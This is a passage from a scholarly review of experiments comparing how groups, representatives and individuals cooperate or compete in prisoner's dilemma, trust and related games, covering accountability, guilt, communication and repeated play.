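Hopthrow (2006), in *Social Dilemmas*, asked 281 people whether they preferred to cooperate in a game, then formed groups of only cooperators or only non-cooperators. Each group discussed the game and agreed on a decision before its members made their own choices. The groups of non-cooperators cooperated as much as the groups of cooperators when the payoffs made the benefit of cooperating easy to demonstrate, but less when it was harder to demonstrate. How easy the benefit was to demonstrate did not affect people's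 preferences before the discussion, so the discussion seems to have changed their minds.

This supports the idea that groups treat a dilemma as a problem to solve, but it counts against the idea that they solve it by finding the most selfish choice. Each member could still have earned more by breaking the agreement. If a group had followed standard game theory, its members would have finished with 200 points each.

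The important difference between Hopthrow's experiment and a game between groups may be who takes part in the discussion. Hopthrow's groups included everyone whose choice mattered, so their members could agree on what all of them would do. In the usual discontinuity experiment, three people can agree only on their own group's choice, and their best choice is to compete. Better understanding of the incentives could therefore lead to cooperation in Hopthrow's groups and competition in the usual experiment.

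### What happens when the two sides talk

Researchers can test the two explanations by letting the two sides talk to each other. Supporters of the fear-and-greed view expect groups to distrust the other side's promises or exploit them, so communication should widen the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals. If groups instead better understand how both sides could gain, they should use the conversation at least as well as individuals do, and the gap should stay the same or shrink.

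The evidence favours fear and greed as explanations over a better understanding of the incentives. In their 2003 review, Wildschut and colleagues found a larger gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals when communication was free. Garza, Becker and Kugler also found that free discussion before the choice greatly widened the gap.

In Morgan and Tindale's study, groups both reasoned better and competed more than individuals. They earned more points in the bargaining task, so they were better at finding agreements that served them. But they also broke their agreements more often, even after a cooperative bargaining task. Morgan and Tindale concluded that group members shared motives for breaking an agreement, and that these motives depended on whether the other side was a group or an individual.

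But this test is less decisive than it looks, because the promises were not binding and each side still earned more by competing after any conversation. A group that understood this would compete whatever had been said, while an individual who had just promised a stranger to cooperate might feel unable to compete. Talking would then widen the gap because individuals are more open to social pressure, which is part of what Charness and Sutter claim. The result counts mainly against the more optimistic idea that groups are better at reaching agreements and therefore at keeping them.

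In 2007 Wildschut and Insko reviewed the competing explanations and concluded that the evidence was generally more consistent with fear and greed than with the view that discussion helps groups understand the game, which they called the group decision-making perspective. The two perspectives differed on the effect of communication, among other points, and the other conditions in the 2003 review also fitted the predictions of fear and greed. Wildschut and Insko added that the discontinuity effect was not yet fully understood.

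Wildschut and Insko are parties to the dispute, since Insko had helped develop the fear-and-greed explanation and both had helped write the 2003 review, which based its predictions on that explanation. Their verdict may still be right, and their side did predict the communication result. But nearly all of their evidence came from experiments designed to look for fear and greed, and such experiments may be poor at detecting differences in understanding. Economists have a similar problem, since Kugler, Kocher and Sutter all ran several of the experiments they later reviewed.

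Kugler and colleagues offer a more useful way to see the disagreement by separating a player's decision into three steps: understanding the rules, predicting what the other side will do, and choosing. Groups may be better than individuals at the first step because members can correct one another's mistakes. They may also be more distrustful at the second and greedier at the third. On this view, more than one explanation can be right, but an experiment has to show which step made the difference.

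### When better reasoners should cooperate

Unlike other explanations, the understanding view predicts that better reasoners will compete more in a single round but cooperate more when cooperation benefits them over time.

Suppose two sides play repeatedly with Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, and one cooperates until the other competes, then never cooperates again. If the other side competes, it gains 70 points in that round but earns at most 75 in each later round instead of 105. It loses at least 30 points each time, so it is worse off overall after three more rounds. A group that sees this should pass up the 70 points more often than an individual who doesn't, so the gap between groups and individuals should reverse when the game is likely to continue.

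Some evidence from other games gives the prediction mixed support. Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans studied people who could use up a resource now or leave some for later. According to Kugler and colleagues, groups were less short-sighted than individuals when they had the resource to themselves, but more competitive when they shared it with others who might take what they left.

In the similar centipede game, two players take turns either stopping the game or letting a pot of money grow. A player who lets it grow earns less than by stopping if the other player stops at the next turn. Because the game has a known last turn, a purely selfish player should stop immediately. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment with individuals, the first player did so in only 37 of 662 games. Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer found that groups stopped earlier than individuals, closer to the theoretical prediction,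 and so gave up much of the money they could have earned together.

Neither game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a side can respond to each competitive choice with one of its own. In such a game, fear gives a group no reason to cooperate more than an individual would. Greed might give it one, because 105 points a round eventually adds up to more than 175 points once and 75 a round afterwards, but only if the group thinks far enough ahead to realize this.

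## Whether one person deciding for a group competes more

A representative who decides alone hears no arguments from teammates but still wins or loses money for them. The three explanations of the discontinuity effect lead to different predictions about what the representative will do.

If fear and greed cause the effect, a representative should compete more than an individual but less than a group whose members confer. He still faces another group and has the usual reasons to distrust it. He lacks his teammates' encouragement, but Song (2004), in *Trust and Reciprocity*, suggests that people may think it altruistic to be selfish on a group's behalf.

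If people feel a duty to their group, a representative's behavior should depend on whether he has to answer to the group. Machiavelli told rulers not to mind being blamed for vices that were needed to save the state, and a leader whose people will judge him by results has reason to follow this advice. A leader who answers to nobody can more easily follow ordinary rules of fairness.

If groups compete because discussion helps them understand the game, a lone representative should play like an individual. But Cooper and Kagel mention that he may think harder when someone else's money is at stake, which could make him play differently.

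They also raise a possibility outside the three explanations, that a representative might compete because he is careful with other people's money, even if he is no greedier or more suspicious than anyone else. Cooperating is risky because it leaves a side open to exploitation, and people may take fewer risks when a passive second person shares the consequences, as Bolton, Ockenfels and Stauf found.

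### Leaders who answer to their groups

In the first of two experiments, Pinter and colleagues found that group leaders who were accountable to their groups competed more than individuals did. So groups can be more competitive than individuals even when one person makes the choice.

Research on bargaining has produced similar findings. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* summarises work which found that representatives who must answer to their side make fewer concessions, use more contentious tactics and reach fewer agreements than those who don't have to. Song cites a finding by Mosterd and Rutte that representatives demand more when they believe their constituents are anxious to win. These representatives seem to act on what they think their side wants, which may not be what it actually wants.

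In their second experiment, Pinter and colleagues looked at leaders who did not have to answer to their groups. They reasoned that such leaders are under pressure to cooperate, as individuals are, but need some motive to behave morally. Guilt could be that motive, even when nobody will complain. Among people who were highly prone to guilt, unaccountable leaders competed less than accountable ones and did not differ significantly from individuals.

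Later summaries sometimes leave out the condition about guilt. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* reports only that accountable leaders competed more than unaccountable leaders or individuals. Cohen and Insko (2008), in *War and Peace*, list independent leadership as a possible way to reduce conflict between groups, along with considering future consequences, empathy for the other group, and coordination. Pinter and colleagues' second experiment supports independent leadership mainly for leaders who readily feel guilt, since unaccountable leaders who feel little guilt may still want the money.

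Experimenters can assign accountability at random, but they can only measure how prone to guilt people are. Guilt-prone people may also be kinder or more anxious than others, and any of these differences could explain why they competed less. The lack of a significant difference between the leaders and individuals also doesn't prove that they behaved identically.

Still, fear or better understanding alone can't easily explain the result, because being accountable to one's own side changes neither the opponent nor the payoffs. The result also fits Cohen and colleagues' earlier finding that guilt-prone group members voted more competitively after imagining their teammates' feelings. Guilt seems to make people considerate of whoever they feel they might let down. If so, independent leaders who are constantly reminded of the people they represent may become less fair to outsiders.

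### The same people, alone and for a group

In *Trust and reciprocity behavior and behavioral forecasts* (Song, 2008), people played the trust game both for themselves and as representatives of three-person groups, deciding alone and in private. They sent and returned less as representatives, in both the main study and a follow-up.

Song's 2004 paper describes an experiment of this kind with 108 business students. Each played once as an individual and once as a representative, and half started as representatives. Groups of three first spent five minutes on riddles and a reading question, chose a group name and wrote it on name tags. The members then returned to their seats and could not talk again.

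Individuals started with $5 each and groups with $15. Each member made a decision for the whole group, a random draw determined which decision counted, and the three members shared the proceeds equally. Everyone was anonymous, so representatives had no reason to expect praise or blame. The table gives the average results, with amounts sent per person.

| | Individuals | Representatives |
|---|---|---|
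| **Sent, out of $5** | $3.74 | $3.06 |
| **Returned for each dollar sent** | $1.40 | $0.99 |

By these averages, an individual who sent a dollar to another individual gained 40 cents, while a representative who sent a dollar to another representative lost a cent.

The amounts returned are more informative than the amounts sent. A representative might send less because he is afraid or careful. But the second player already has the money and knows what the first player did, so he takes no risk by returning some of it. If he returns less, he must want more for his own side, feel more obligated to it, or care less about the other side.

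Personal greed is not enough to explain the difference, because representatives had less to gain personally than individuals did. Suppose a representative chose to keep an extra dollar per member. His decision had a one-in-three chance of counting, so on average he gained 33 cents and his two teammates gained 67 cents between them. The other group lost an average of a dollar in total. An individual who kept an extra dollar gained all of it, and his opponent lost a dollar.

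Someone who ignored his teammates should have been more generous as a representative, because generosity cost him less. The students were less generous, so they probably either took their teammates' earnings into account or cared less about the people on the other side.

The random draw may also have weakened the representatives' sense of responsibility, since any one decision would probably not count. Song acknowledges that the draw could have made the role feel less important, but cites two earlier experiments in which this kind of procedure did not change behaviour in simple games.

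Representatives who expected their teammates to be generous were more generous themselves, with correlations of 0.53 for sending and 0.55 for returning. They may have been trying to do what the group wanted. Or the group may not have influenced them, and generous representatives may have expected generous teammates because people often assume that others resemble them.

Song also asked students who sent money how much they would return in the other role, and those who received it how much they would send. The students did not expect themselves or others to act differently when deciding for a group. The difference therefore doesn't seem to have been obvious to them, which makes it less likely that they changed their behaviour to please the experimenter.

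Students sent less to representatives without clearly expecting to get less back, which also makes fear a weaker explanation for the smaller amounts sent. Song did find that expecting to get money back made people more willing to send it, so fear may explain differences in trust between people better than it explains why the same people trusted less as representatives.

Another 2004 paper by Song, *Trust and Reciprocity*, reports a companion experiment in which the groups talked. The 144 students played alone and then in groups of three that had to reach a consensus. The groups sent about as much per person as individuals did ($3.65 against $3.35), but returned only 55 cents for each dollar sent, compared with $1.39 for individuals.

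Acting as a representative reduced the return by 41 cents, and deciding as a group reduced it by 84 cents. If the two experiments are comparable, representation without discussion lowered returns about half as much as a group decision did. But everyone in the companion experiment played alone first, so some of the drop could be an order effect. Groups also behave inconsistently in this game. *Trust between individuals and groups*, by Kugler, Bornstein and colleagues, found that groups sent less than individuals but were just as trustworthy.

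Men and women may also respond differently to representing a group. Song, Cadsby and Morris (2004), in *Other‐Regarding Behavior and Behavioral Forecasts*, studied people who divided money with a passive recipient. Men were significantly more selfish when responsible for a group than when deciding for themselves, while women behaved much the same in both cases. An experiment with only one sex, such as the Southampton experiment on accountability, could therefore mislead about representatives in general.

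### Paying for protection

In *Cautious Defection*, Atanasov and Kunreuther (2016) tested representatives in an interdependent security game, the same type Gong and colleagues used, in which one side's payment for protection also helps the other. For example, one division of a company may suffer a loss so large that it bankrupts all the others, so a division that invests in safety also protects the rest of the company.

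Atanasov and Kunreuther also compared certain losses with larger but uncertain ones. When losses were certain, the game was a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, with investing as the cooperative choice. Participants played either for themselves or as one of three representatives whose choices were equally likely to determine the group's payoffs. The groups did not deliberate.

The table shows the percentage of rounds in which they invested.

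| | Individuals | Representatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain losses** | 80 | 62 |
| **Uncertain losses** | 40 | 46 |

Representatives cooperated 18 percentage points less than individuals when losses were certain and 6 points more when losses were uncertain, although the second difference could be due to chance. The change in this gap between the two versions was statistically significant.

Atanasov and Kunreuther conclude that representatives are both more competitive and more cautious than individuals. A representative who declines to invest saves his group money when losses are certain but could expose it to a large loss when they are uncertain, so in the uncertain case caution gives him a reason to invest. A follow-up study supported this explanation by linking people's choices to how risky they thought investing was.

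Caution does not explain the whole pattern, because representatives also invested less when losses were uncertain. Their investment rate fell by 16 points, compared with 40 for individuals.

Representatives again moved in the same direction as groups, in this case the groups in Gong and colleagues' study, which discussed their decisions, but not nearly as far. The differences were 18 and 6 points for representatives and about 48 and 31 for those groups. These figures are only roughly comparable because Gong and colleagues estimated theirs with a statistical model.

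Gong, Baron and Kunreuther (2013), in *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?*, found that group members worried more about risk because they wanted to avoid guilt and blame after a bad outcome. A representative can have the same worry without talking to anyone. He may feel guilty if he refuses to pay for protection and his teammates then suffer a large loss. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, he may worry more about trusting an opponent who then exploits his group. The same concern for teammates could therefore make him pay for protection in one game and compete in the other.

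### Deciding for a silent partner

Other results suggest that deciding for someone else changes very little. Cooper and Kagel paired students and randomly chose one student in each pair to decide for both throughout the session. The decider knew his choices would determine his partner's earnings, and each received the full payoff. The partner could see the choices and results, but the two could not communicate.

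Cooper and Kagel also invited the silent partners to enter the choices they would have made, partly to make it harder for others to see who the deciders were. Deciders never saw these entries. The two sets of choices correlated at only 0.47, so many partners would have played differently but could not tell the deciders.

Each pair played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against other pairs. A complete series of rounds against the same opponent is called a supergame, and after every round there was a 90 per cent chance that it would continue. The table shows how often both sides cooperated in the first round of a supergame, at the start and end of the sessions that Cooper and Kagel compared.

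| | First supergame | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | 26% | 44% |
| **Deciders with a silent partner** | 25% | 56% |

In the first round of the first supergame, neither side knew how the other played, so their choices should have been independent. If both sides cooperated in 25 per cent of matches, about half of the deciders must have cooperated, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By the same calculation, about 51 per cent of individuals cooperated. Deciders and individuals therefore competed at almost the same rate, whereas about 60 per cent of pairs that decided jointly competed.

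By the last supergame, matches between deciders began with mutual cooperation 12 percentage points more often than matches between individuals. Deciders also switched between cooperating and competing more often than individuals did, 1.89 times per supergame compared with 1.29. Neither difference was statistically significant after Cooper and Kagel controlled for other factors.

Cooper and Kagel conclude that having a partner had no effect in itself and that teams behaved differently because they talked and decided jointly. The first claim is too strong, because they ran only four sessions with silent partners and a difference of 12 points is large enough to matter if it is real. But they found no sign that deciders were more competitive than individuals, and the later difference was in the opposite direction.

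### Why the results differ

The table compares the designs of the three experiments in which representatives could not consult anyone.

| | Song | Atanasov and Kunreuther | Cooper and Kagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People on each side** | Three | Three | Two |
| **Whose choice counts** | One of three, at random | One of three, at random | The same person throughout |
| **Discussion of the choice** | None | None | None |
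| **Effect on teammates' pay** | Members share the proceeds equally | One member's choices determine the group's payoffs | Each member receives the full payoff |
| **Rounds with the same opponent** | One | A fixed number | Ten on average, with no known end |
| **Representatives compared with individuals** | Less trusting and less generous | Less cooperative when losses are certain | No clear difference |

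Discussion is clearly not necessary for representatives to compete more, since they did so without it in two of these experiments. But it may make some of the differences larger. Groups that talked differed more from individuals than representatives did, both in the security game and in how much they returned in the trust game. This was not true of the money sent, since Song's groups sent about as much as individuals while representatives sent less. Where the differences were larger, shared self-interest or better understanding could have added to whatever a representative already feels.

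The role of accountability is harder to judge. It mattered for Pinter and colleagues' leaders, and its absence could explain why Cooper and Kagel's deciders behaved like individuals. But Song's representatives also chose anonymously and never had to explain themselves, and they still became less generous. Accountability therefore seems to strengthen the effect without being essential to it. The Southampton experiment on accountability is consistent with this, although the small gap among people who chose privately could be due to chance.

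Representatives affected their teammates' earnings in all three experiments, so shared pay alone can't be enough to make them more competitive. It may still be necessary, but none of the experiments tested whether loyalty to the group's name or a wish to win would make representatives more competitive when they couldn't affect their teammates' earnings.

The number of teammates may matter. Representatives in Song's experiment and in Atanasov and Kunreuther's acted for two other people, while those in Cooper and Kagel's acted for one, and a pair may not feel much like a group. Song's groups had also solved riddles together and given themselves a name. Experiments with minimal groups suggest that a label can increase competition, so these activities could have had an effect. But Song's experiment differed from Cooper and Kagel's in both group size and group identity, so comparing them can't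 show which was responsible.

Repetition may also explain the disagreement. Cooperating can benefit each side when the same two sides keep meeting, so a loyal representative and a selfish individual could both cooperate for different reasons. But repetition does not always remove the difference. Atanasov and Kunreuther's representatives competed more even though they met the same opponent repeatedly. However, they knew that the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, which leaves less reason to cooperate towards the end.

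Song's design was also better at detecting small differences, because each student served as his own comparison. The amount sent fell by about half a standard deviation. Cooper and Kagel compared different people in each condition, so they could more easily have missed a difference of that size. This lower sensitivity would not explain why their deciders and individuals were almost identical in the first round, but small samples can hide a real difference by chance.

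In all three experiments, individuals played only other individuals and representatives played only other representatives, so the results can't separate the effect of acting for a group from the effect of facing one. A student in Song's experiment may have returned less because he felt responsible for two teammates, or because he found it easier to disappoint three people than one. Earlier experiments with groups suggest that belonging to a group matters more than facing one, but in those experiments the members decided together. To find out whether the same is true of representatives, researchers would need to have them play individuals as well as other representatives.

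## Whether the difference survives repeated play

When the same two sides meet repeatedly, even a greedy group should cooperate if it understands the incentives. A frightened group that understands them may still compete if it doubts that its opponent understands them. Repeated play therefore tests both how well groups understand the incentives and whether they trust the other side enough to cooperate.

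### One opponent and little chance to learn

Most psychological experiments repeat the game but give players little chance to learn from it. In the usual design, as Cooper and Kagel describe it, each side plays one supergame against one opponent, and the experimenter says only that it will last between a minimum and a maximum number of rounds. A group can see how this opponent responds, but if both sides start competing early on, neither can start over with a new opponent.

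Playing more rounds within a single match seems to do little to narrow the gap between groups and individuals or to increase cooperation. In Takemura and Yuki's experiment, the gap did not change significantly over ten rounds. Cooper and Kagel likewise found that mutual cooperation changed little after the first few rounds of a match. Most of the change in their experiment came between matches, which the older experiments could not show.

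Insko, Schopler and colleagues (2001) nevertheless found, in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity Reduction Through the Anticipation of Future Interaction*, that the gap between groups and individuals narrowed when players expected to interact again. Greed can explain this, since exploiting an opponent is less attractive when the opponent can retaliate later.

Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser (2006) argue in *"Better to be safe than to be sorry"* that what they call cautious reciprocation can eliminate the effect altogether. A cautious side protects itself at first and cooperates once its opponent does. This strategy should work well against an opponent who is willing to cooperate first, which is consistent with the smaller gap that Wildschut and colleagues found with reciprocating opponents. But if both sides wait for the other to cooperate, they will compete throughout the game, and each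 will have good evidence that the other is hostile.

### How much trust cooperation requires

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how long the game is likely to last. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a supergame lasted ten rounds on average, and a side could always expect nine more after the current one.

One simple plan is to always compete. Another is to cooperate until the other side competes, and then compete for the rest of the supergame. The table shows each plan's average earnings, in points, under Cooper and Kagel's payoffs.

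| | Opponent cooperates until betrayed | Opponent always competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until betrayed** | 10 × 105 = 1,050 | 5 + 9 × 75 = 680 |
| **Always compete** | 175 + 9 × 75 = 850 | 10 × 75 = 750 |

Trying to cooperate earns 70 points less than competing from the start if the opponent always competes, but 200 points more if the opponent is willing to cooperate. Let *p* be the chance that the opponent is willing to cooperate. The cooperative plan then earns 680 + 370*p* on average and the competitive plan earns 750 + 100*p*. The two are equal when 270*p* = 70, so the cooperative plan earns more on average if *p* is above about 0.26.

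A side should therefore cooperate even if it thinks the opponent will probably compete, as long as it sees more than roughly a one-in-four chance that the opponent won't.

Cooperation requires much more trust in shorter games. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, a supergame lasts five rounds on average, and players can expect to earn more by cooperating than by competing only if they are more than 58 per cent sure that their opponent will reciprocate. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, cooperating no longer earns more even if the opponent is certain to reciprocate.

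The calculation leaves out many things that real players do, such as forgiving a betrayal or competing once before trying to cooperate. Economists still find it useful because people cooperate less in experiments where the required belief is higher. It also shows how two groups could both understand the game and still compete throughout, if each saw a 20 per cent chance that the other would cooperate, which is below the required 26 per cent.

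### Teams started lower and finished higher

In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, Kagel and McGee (2016) had 51 two-person teams and 52 individuals play ten-round supergames against a series of opponents. Everyone knew that each supergame would end after the tenth round. Cooper and Kagel later used the same payoffs and procedures with 58 teams and 104 individuals, but their supergames had no known end. In both experiments, teams played only teams and individuals played only individuals. Teammates could send each other typed messages, but opponents could not communicate.

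The table shows how often both sides cooperated in the first round of a supergame. Some sessions finished sooner than others, so the last column uses the latest supergame that both teams and individuals reached.

| | First supergame | Last supergame compared |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten rounds, individuals** | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| **Ten rounds, teams** | 12.0% | 52.0% |
| **No known end, individuals** | 19.2% | 36.5% |
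| **No known end, teams** | 10.3% | 55.2% |

(The rates for games with no known end cover all six pairs of sessions. The comparison with silent partners used only four of them.)

In both experiments, teams cooperated with each other less than individuals did in the first supergame, as the psychologists had found. But after several supergames, teams started by cooperating more often than individuals did.

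The evidence for the initial difference is stronger in the ten-round games, where 3 of 25 team matches and 12 of 26 individual matches began with mutual cooperation, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the games with no known end, the figures were 3 of 29 and 10 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The later reversal has better support. Cooper and Kagel found a clear increase in cooperation for teams but not for individuals. A cautious test that treated each session as one observation gave only weak evidence that the teams' increase was larger (p = 0.075), but regressions that controlled for players' experience and the length of supergames gave stronger evidence.

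The reversal in the ten-round games happened partly because individuals became less cooperative. Their rate of mutual cooperation in the first round fell from an average of 41.0 per cent in the first three supergames to 31.7 per cent in later ones, while the teams' rate rose from 26.7 to 51.0 per cent. Individuals also cooperated far more at first in the ten-round games than in the games with no known end, although a known end should make cooperation harder to sustain. Because individuals' cooperation varies this much, the size of any gap between them and teams may not carry over from one experiment to another.

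The last round of the ten-round games is more informative about players' motives, because competing earns 70 more points and the opponent can no longer retaliate. In that round, 9.8 per cent of Kagel and McGee's teams cooperated, compared with 26.9 per cent of individuals. Teams learned to open with cooperation more often than individuals did, but they were less likely to cooperate when they had nothing left to gain from it.

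This pattern suggests that the teams cooperated because it was in their interest, and probably not because experience had made them kinder or more attached to fairness. The discontinuity effect had not disappeared, since teams still competed more than individuals in the one round that resembled a single game.

That pattern largely fits the understanding view, but a greedy group that kept track of the rounds would behave the same way. Under strict game theory, players should compete from the start when everyone knows which round is last. If both sides will compete in round ten, the last round, whatever happens, cooperating in round nine can't influence round ten, and the same argument works backwards to round one. With practice, teams departed from this strategy by cooperating more in the first round, but they followed it more closely than individuals in the last round by competing more.

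### From fear to leading by example

Cooper and Kagel had research assistants read the teams' typed discussions alongside their choices and identify each team's plan. In the first supergame, 55 per cent of teams planned simply to keep competing. The most common reason was distrust, which came up in 42 per cent of cases. About half as many teams thought only about the immediate payoff and not about how their choice would affect the rest of the game.

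Teams that discussed distrust were less likely to cooperate in the first round, and teams that discussed the benefits to both sides were more likely to. The talk of distrust may have been a convenient argument, as it may have been in the discussions that Insko and Schopler recorded. But nobody asked these teams to justify themselves, and the explanation they gave most often was fear of ending up with 5 points.

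Their fear was only slightly exaggerated. If opponents' first choices were independent, a mutual cooperation rate of 10.3 per cent means that about 32 per cent of teams cooperated, just above the 26 per cent needed for cooperating to earn more points. If all of those teams were willing to keep cooperating, a team that knew the true rate would have gained about 17 points (7 cents) over a whole supergame by trying to cooperate, on a total of nearly 800. By the last supergame compared, the same calculation suggests that about 74 per cent of teams cooperated in the first round, and a team would have gained about 130 points by trying to cooperate.

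Most teams that changed their approach did so before the evidence was that strong. They had realised that both sides would earn more by cooperating, but they couldn't speak to their opponents to arrange it. One team in Cooper and Kagel's study complained that with a single sentence to the other side, "we'd have it made". In 53 per cent of the switches to cooperation in the study, the team cooperated first in the hope that the other side would follow. The proportion was 75 per cent when the switch came in the middle of a supergame. In another 24 per cent of switches, the team wanted to find out what kind of opponent it faced.

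Leading by example is a good bet in such a long game. A team stuck in mutual competition gives up 70 points by cooperating for one round. If the opponent follows in the next round, each side earns 30 more points in each of the nine rounds that remain on average, or 270 in all. Cooperating first is worthwhile if the opponent's chance of following is above 70 ÷ 270, which is again about 26 per cent.

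In practice, teams often improvised. One team competed for two rounds, then cooperated for two while its opponent kept competing. In the fifth round the team went back to competing, but the opponent cooperated. In the sixth the team cooperated again and the opponent competed, and in the seventh both cooperated. By then the team had 445 points, 80 fewer than it would have earned from seven rounds of mutual competition. Three more rounds of mutual cooperation would make up the difference.

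The messages show that both teams were trying to reach the same agreement but repeatedly mistimed their moves. Judging from these choices alone, an outsider might think each team was copying the other's last move. Each team could also have interpreted the other's bad timing as greed, and one did briefly call its opponent selfish.

Most teams that adopted a cooperative plan kept it. Only 3 of the 26 teams that started with a cooperative plan in the first supergame were always competing in their last. Of the 32 teams that planned to always compete in the first supergame, 20 were using a cooperative plan in their last.

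Having to agree helped keep teams from changing course. When teammates discussed only a change from what both sides had been doing, they made the change 54 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they also discussed staying. In matches that opened with mutual cooperation, only 1.4 per cent of pairs of teams had moved to another outcome by the third round, compared with 16.0 per cent of pairs of individuals. People who decided for a silent partner were not as steady as teams, which suggests that the steadiness came from deciding jointly.

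This contrasts with Morgan and Tindale's groups, in which one member who wanted to compete often won over the other two. In Cooper and Kagel's teams, a member who wanted to exploit a cooperative opponent had to overcome a teammate's preference for continuing as before. Joint decisions may therefore make groups more competitive in their first choice but more likely to keep cooperating once they have begun. The same inertia does harm when a match starts badly, because teams were also slower than individuals to leave mutual competition.

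The messages give less support to the idea that two people reason better than one. Cooper and Kagel applied the truth-wins rule, under which a team should do as well as its better member would alone. They treated cooperating in the first round as the right answer because it earned more on average. Teams started below the truth-wins standard and, with experience, only just reached the lower end of the range it predicts. They learned faster than the average individual, but there is no sign that discussion produced insights neither member would have had alone.

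In about 6 per cent of supergames, a team talked itself into a mistaken plan to cooperate until around the tenth round and then compete, because it thought the game was due to end. But the chance of another round was always 90 per cent, however many had been played. Betraying a cooperative opponent who would then never cooperate again lost a team 200 points on average, whether it did so in the tenth round or the first.

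### Mixed results from other games

Cason and Mui (2018), in *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise, in which a random event could reverse a side's intended action. Players chose their strategies from a long list. According to later summaries, three-person groups and individuals cooperated about equally.

Noise makes leading by example harder, because an opponent who sees one cooperative choice can't tell whether it was an offer or an accident. It also gives a suspicious side false evidence of betrayal. If groups were much more fearful than individuals, noise should have hurt them more, so the absence of a difference is weak evidence against a strong fear of groups.

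Cason and Mui also ran a version without noise, in which both groups and individuals cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. This is little evidence about which of them learns faster because, as Cooper and Kagel point out, the payoffs and length of that game made cooperation very attractive. By the calculation above, cooperating was worthwhile if a side saw just a 5 per cent chance that its opponent was willing to cooperate, compared with 26 per cent in Cooper and Kagel's game. Nearly everyone could find the profitable choice, so teams had little room to do better than individuals.

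A market experiment comes closer to a reversal. In *Who acts more like a game theorist?* (Müller and Tan, 2011), two firms sold the same product. The first firm chose how much to produce, and the second saw that choice before making its own. Both sold at a price of 30 minus their total output, and each unit cost 6 to make.

If the second firm cares only about its own profit, the first earns the most by producing 12 units. The second then earns the most by producing 6, and the profits are 72 and 36. If each firm produced 6 units, both would earn 72. But when the first firm produces 6, the second can earn 81 by producing 9, which leaves the first with 54. For the first firm, producing less therefore means trusting the second, much like cooperating first in the prisoner's dilemma.

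Müller and Tan found no significant difference between individuals and three-person groups when they played once, although each version of the one-round game had only nine markets with individuals and six with groups. Over 15 periods, groups that moved first produced significantly less than individuals who did. Groups that moved second also deviated more than individuals from the choice that would have maximised their immediate profit.

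Müller and Tan explain this partly by the different types of people who ended up in a group together. Some second movers chose the most profitable reply each time. Others rewarded restraint and punished overproduction, either because they cared about fairness or because they hoped to influence later play. Members who hoped to influence later play had a practical argument to offer their teammates when the game lasted 15 periods, but not when it lasted only one. Alternatively, first movers may have produced less out of prudence rather than trust, because they had learned that groups retaliate.

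Unlike Cooper and Kagel, Müller and Tan rematched the firms at random within small pools, so a firm did not face the same opponent throughout. Its players gained experience and might meet the same firm again, but they had no continuing relationship to protect. Groups still became more restrained, which suggests that experience matters even without a fixed partner. This is not strong evidence, because there were only four separate pools of groups.

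Teams also seem to be better at enforcing cooperation. Kamei and Tabero (2022), in *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, had either three individuals or three teams of three play a public goods game for 24 periods. In each period, each individual or team received 20 points and decided how many to contribute to a common account. Each point contributed returned 0.6 points to each of the three players (individuals or teams), so the contributor lost 0.4 points but the three together received 1.8. If all three contributed everything, each would have 36 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

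In some conditions, after the first four periods, players voted on whether to discourage free riding with formal fines, whose rate they also voted on, or with informal punishment, in which a player paid to reduce another's earnings. Teams voted more than half the time for fines large enough to make free riding unprofitable, while individuals usually voted for fines that were too small. With informal punishment, teams punished low contributors more often than individuals did, so a smaller share of their punishment fell on those who had contributed most. Teams sustained more cooperation than individuals under both systems.

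Kamei and Tabero call this a discontinuity effect, but they use the term to mean that groups make more efficient decisions than individuals, which in this game meant cooperating more. In the psychological literature, the term means that groups compete more than individuals, so the two findings are opposite despite sharing a name.

The result is good evidence that teams can recognise and apply a useful rule, but weaker evidence about whether they would cooperate more without one. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a side can punish its opponent only by competing, which the opponent may mistake for greed, whereas a fine for free riding is much harder to misread.

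Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, found the opposite, with groups cooperating less than individuals even though the game continued indefinitely. Three players, modelled on political parties, first chose whether to cooperate and then spent money to gain power. Those who cooperated shared the benefits according to the power they held. In one condition, existing power made spending more effective, which gave incumbents an advantage, and cooperation collapsed among both groups and individuals. Groups cooperated less than individuals only without this advantage.

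The payoffs suggest why leading by example may fail in this game. When all three players have equal power, a player who does not cooperate always earns 60 points, before any spending on power. A player who cooperates earns 40 if nobody else does, 50 if one other does, and 110 if both do. So if one player leads and only one follows, both earn less than if they had not cooperated. The leader needs both of the others to join at about the same time, whereas a leader in the two-sided prisoner's dilemma profits as soon as its only opponent cooperates.

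This game also gives groups more to fear. If each of the others cooperates independently with the same probability, that probability has to be above 46 per cent for cooperating to be the better choice in a single round. Players then compete for power in the next stage, which may keep rivalry on their minds. Rosokha and colleagues note this separate competitive stage and say that their setting is more complex than the others. They also simulated groups in which each member proposed a strategy and the group used one of them. These simulated groups cooperated less too, so combining several people's proposals could produce the result without any special group motive, at least in a complicated game.

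### Silence, team size and fresh starts

Neither the teams nor the individuals in Cooper and Kagel's experiment could talk to their opponents, whereas the two sides in most of the older psychological experiments could. This affects the comparison mainly by changing how often individuals cooperate. In the American experiments, where individuals could usually talk to each other, they cooperated about 85 per cent of the time. By the same rough calculation as before, about 60 per cent of Cooper and Kagel's individuals and 74 per cent of their teams cooperated in the first round of the last supergame compared. The teams had overtaken individuals who could not talk either, but they still cooperated less than the individuals in the older experiments, though differences in payoffs and length make this last comparison loose.

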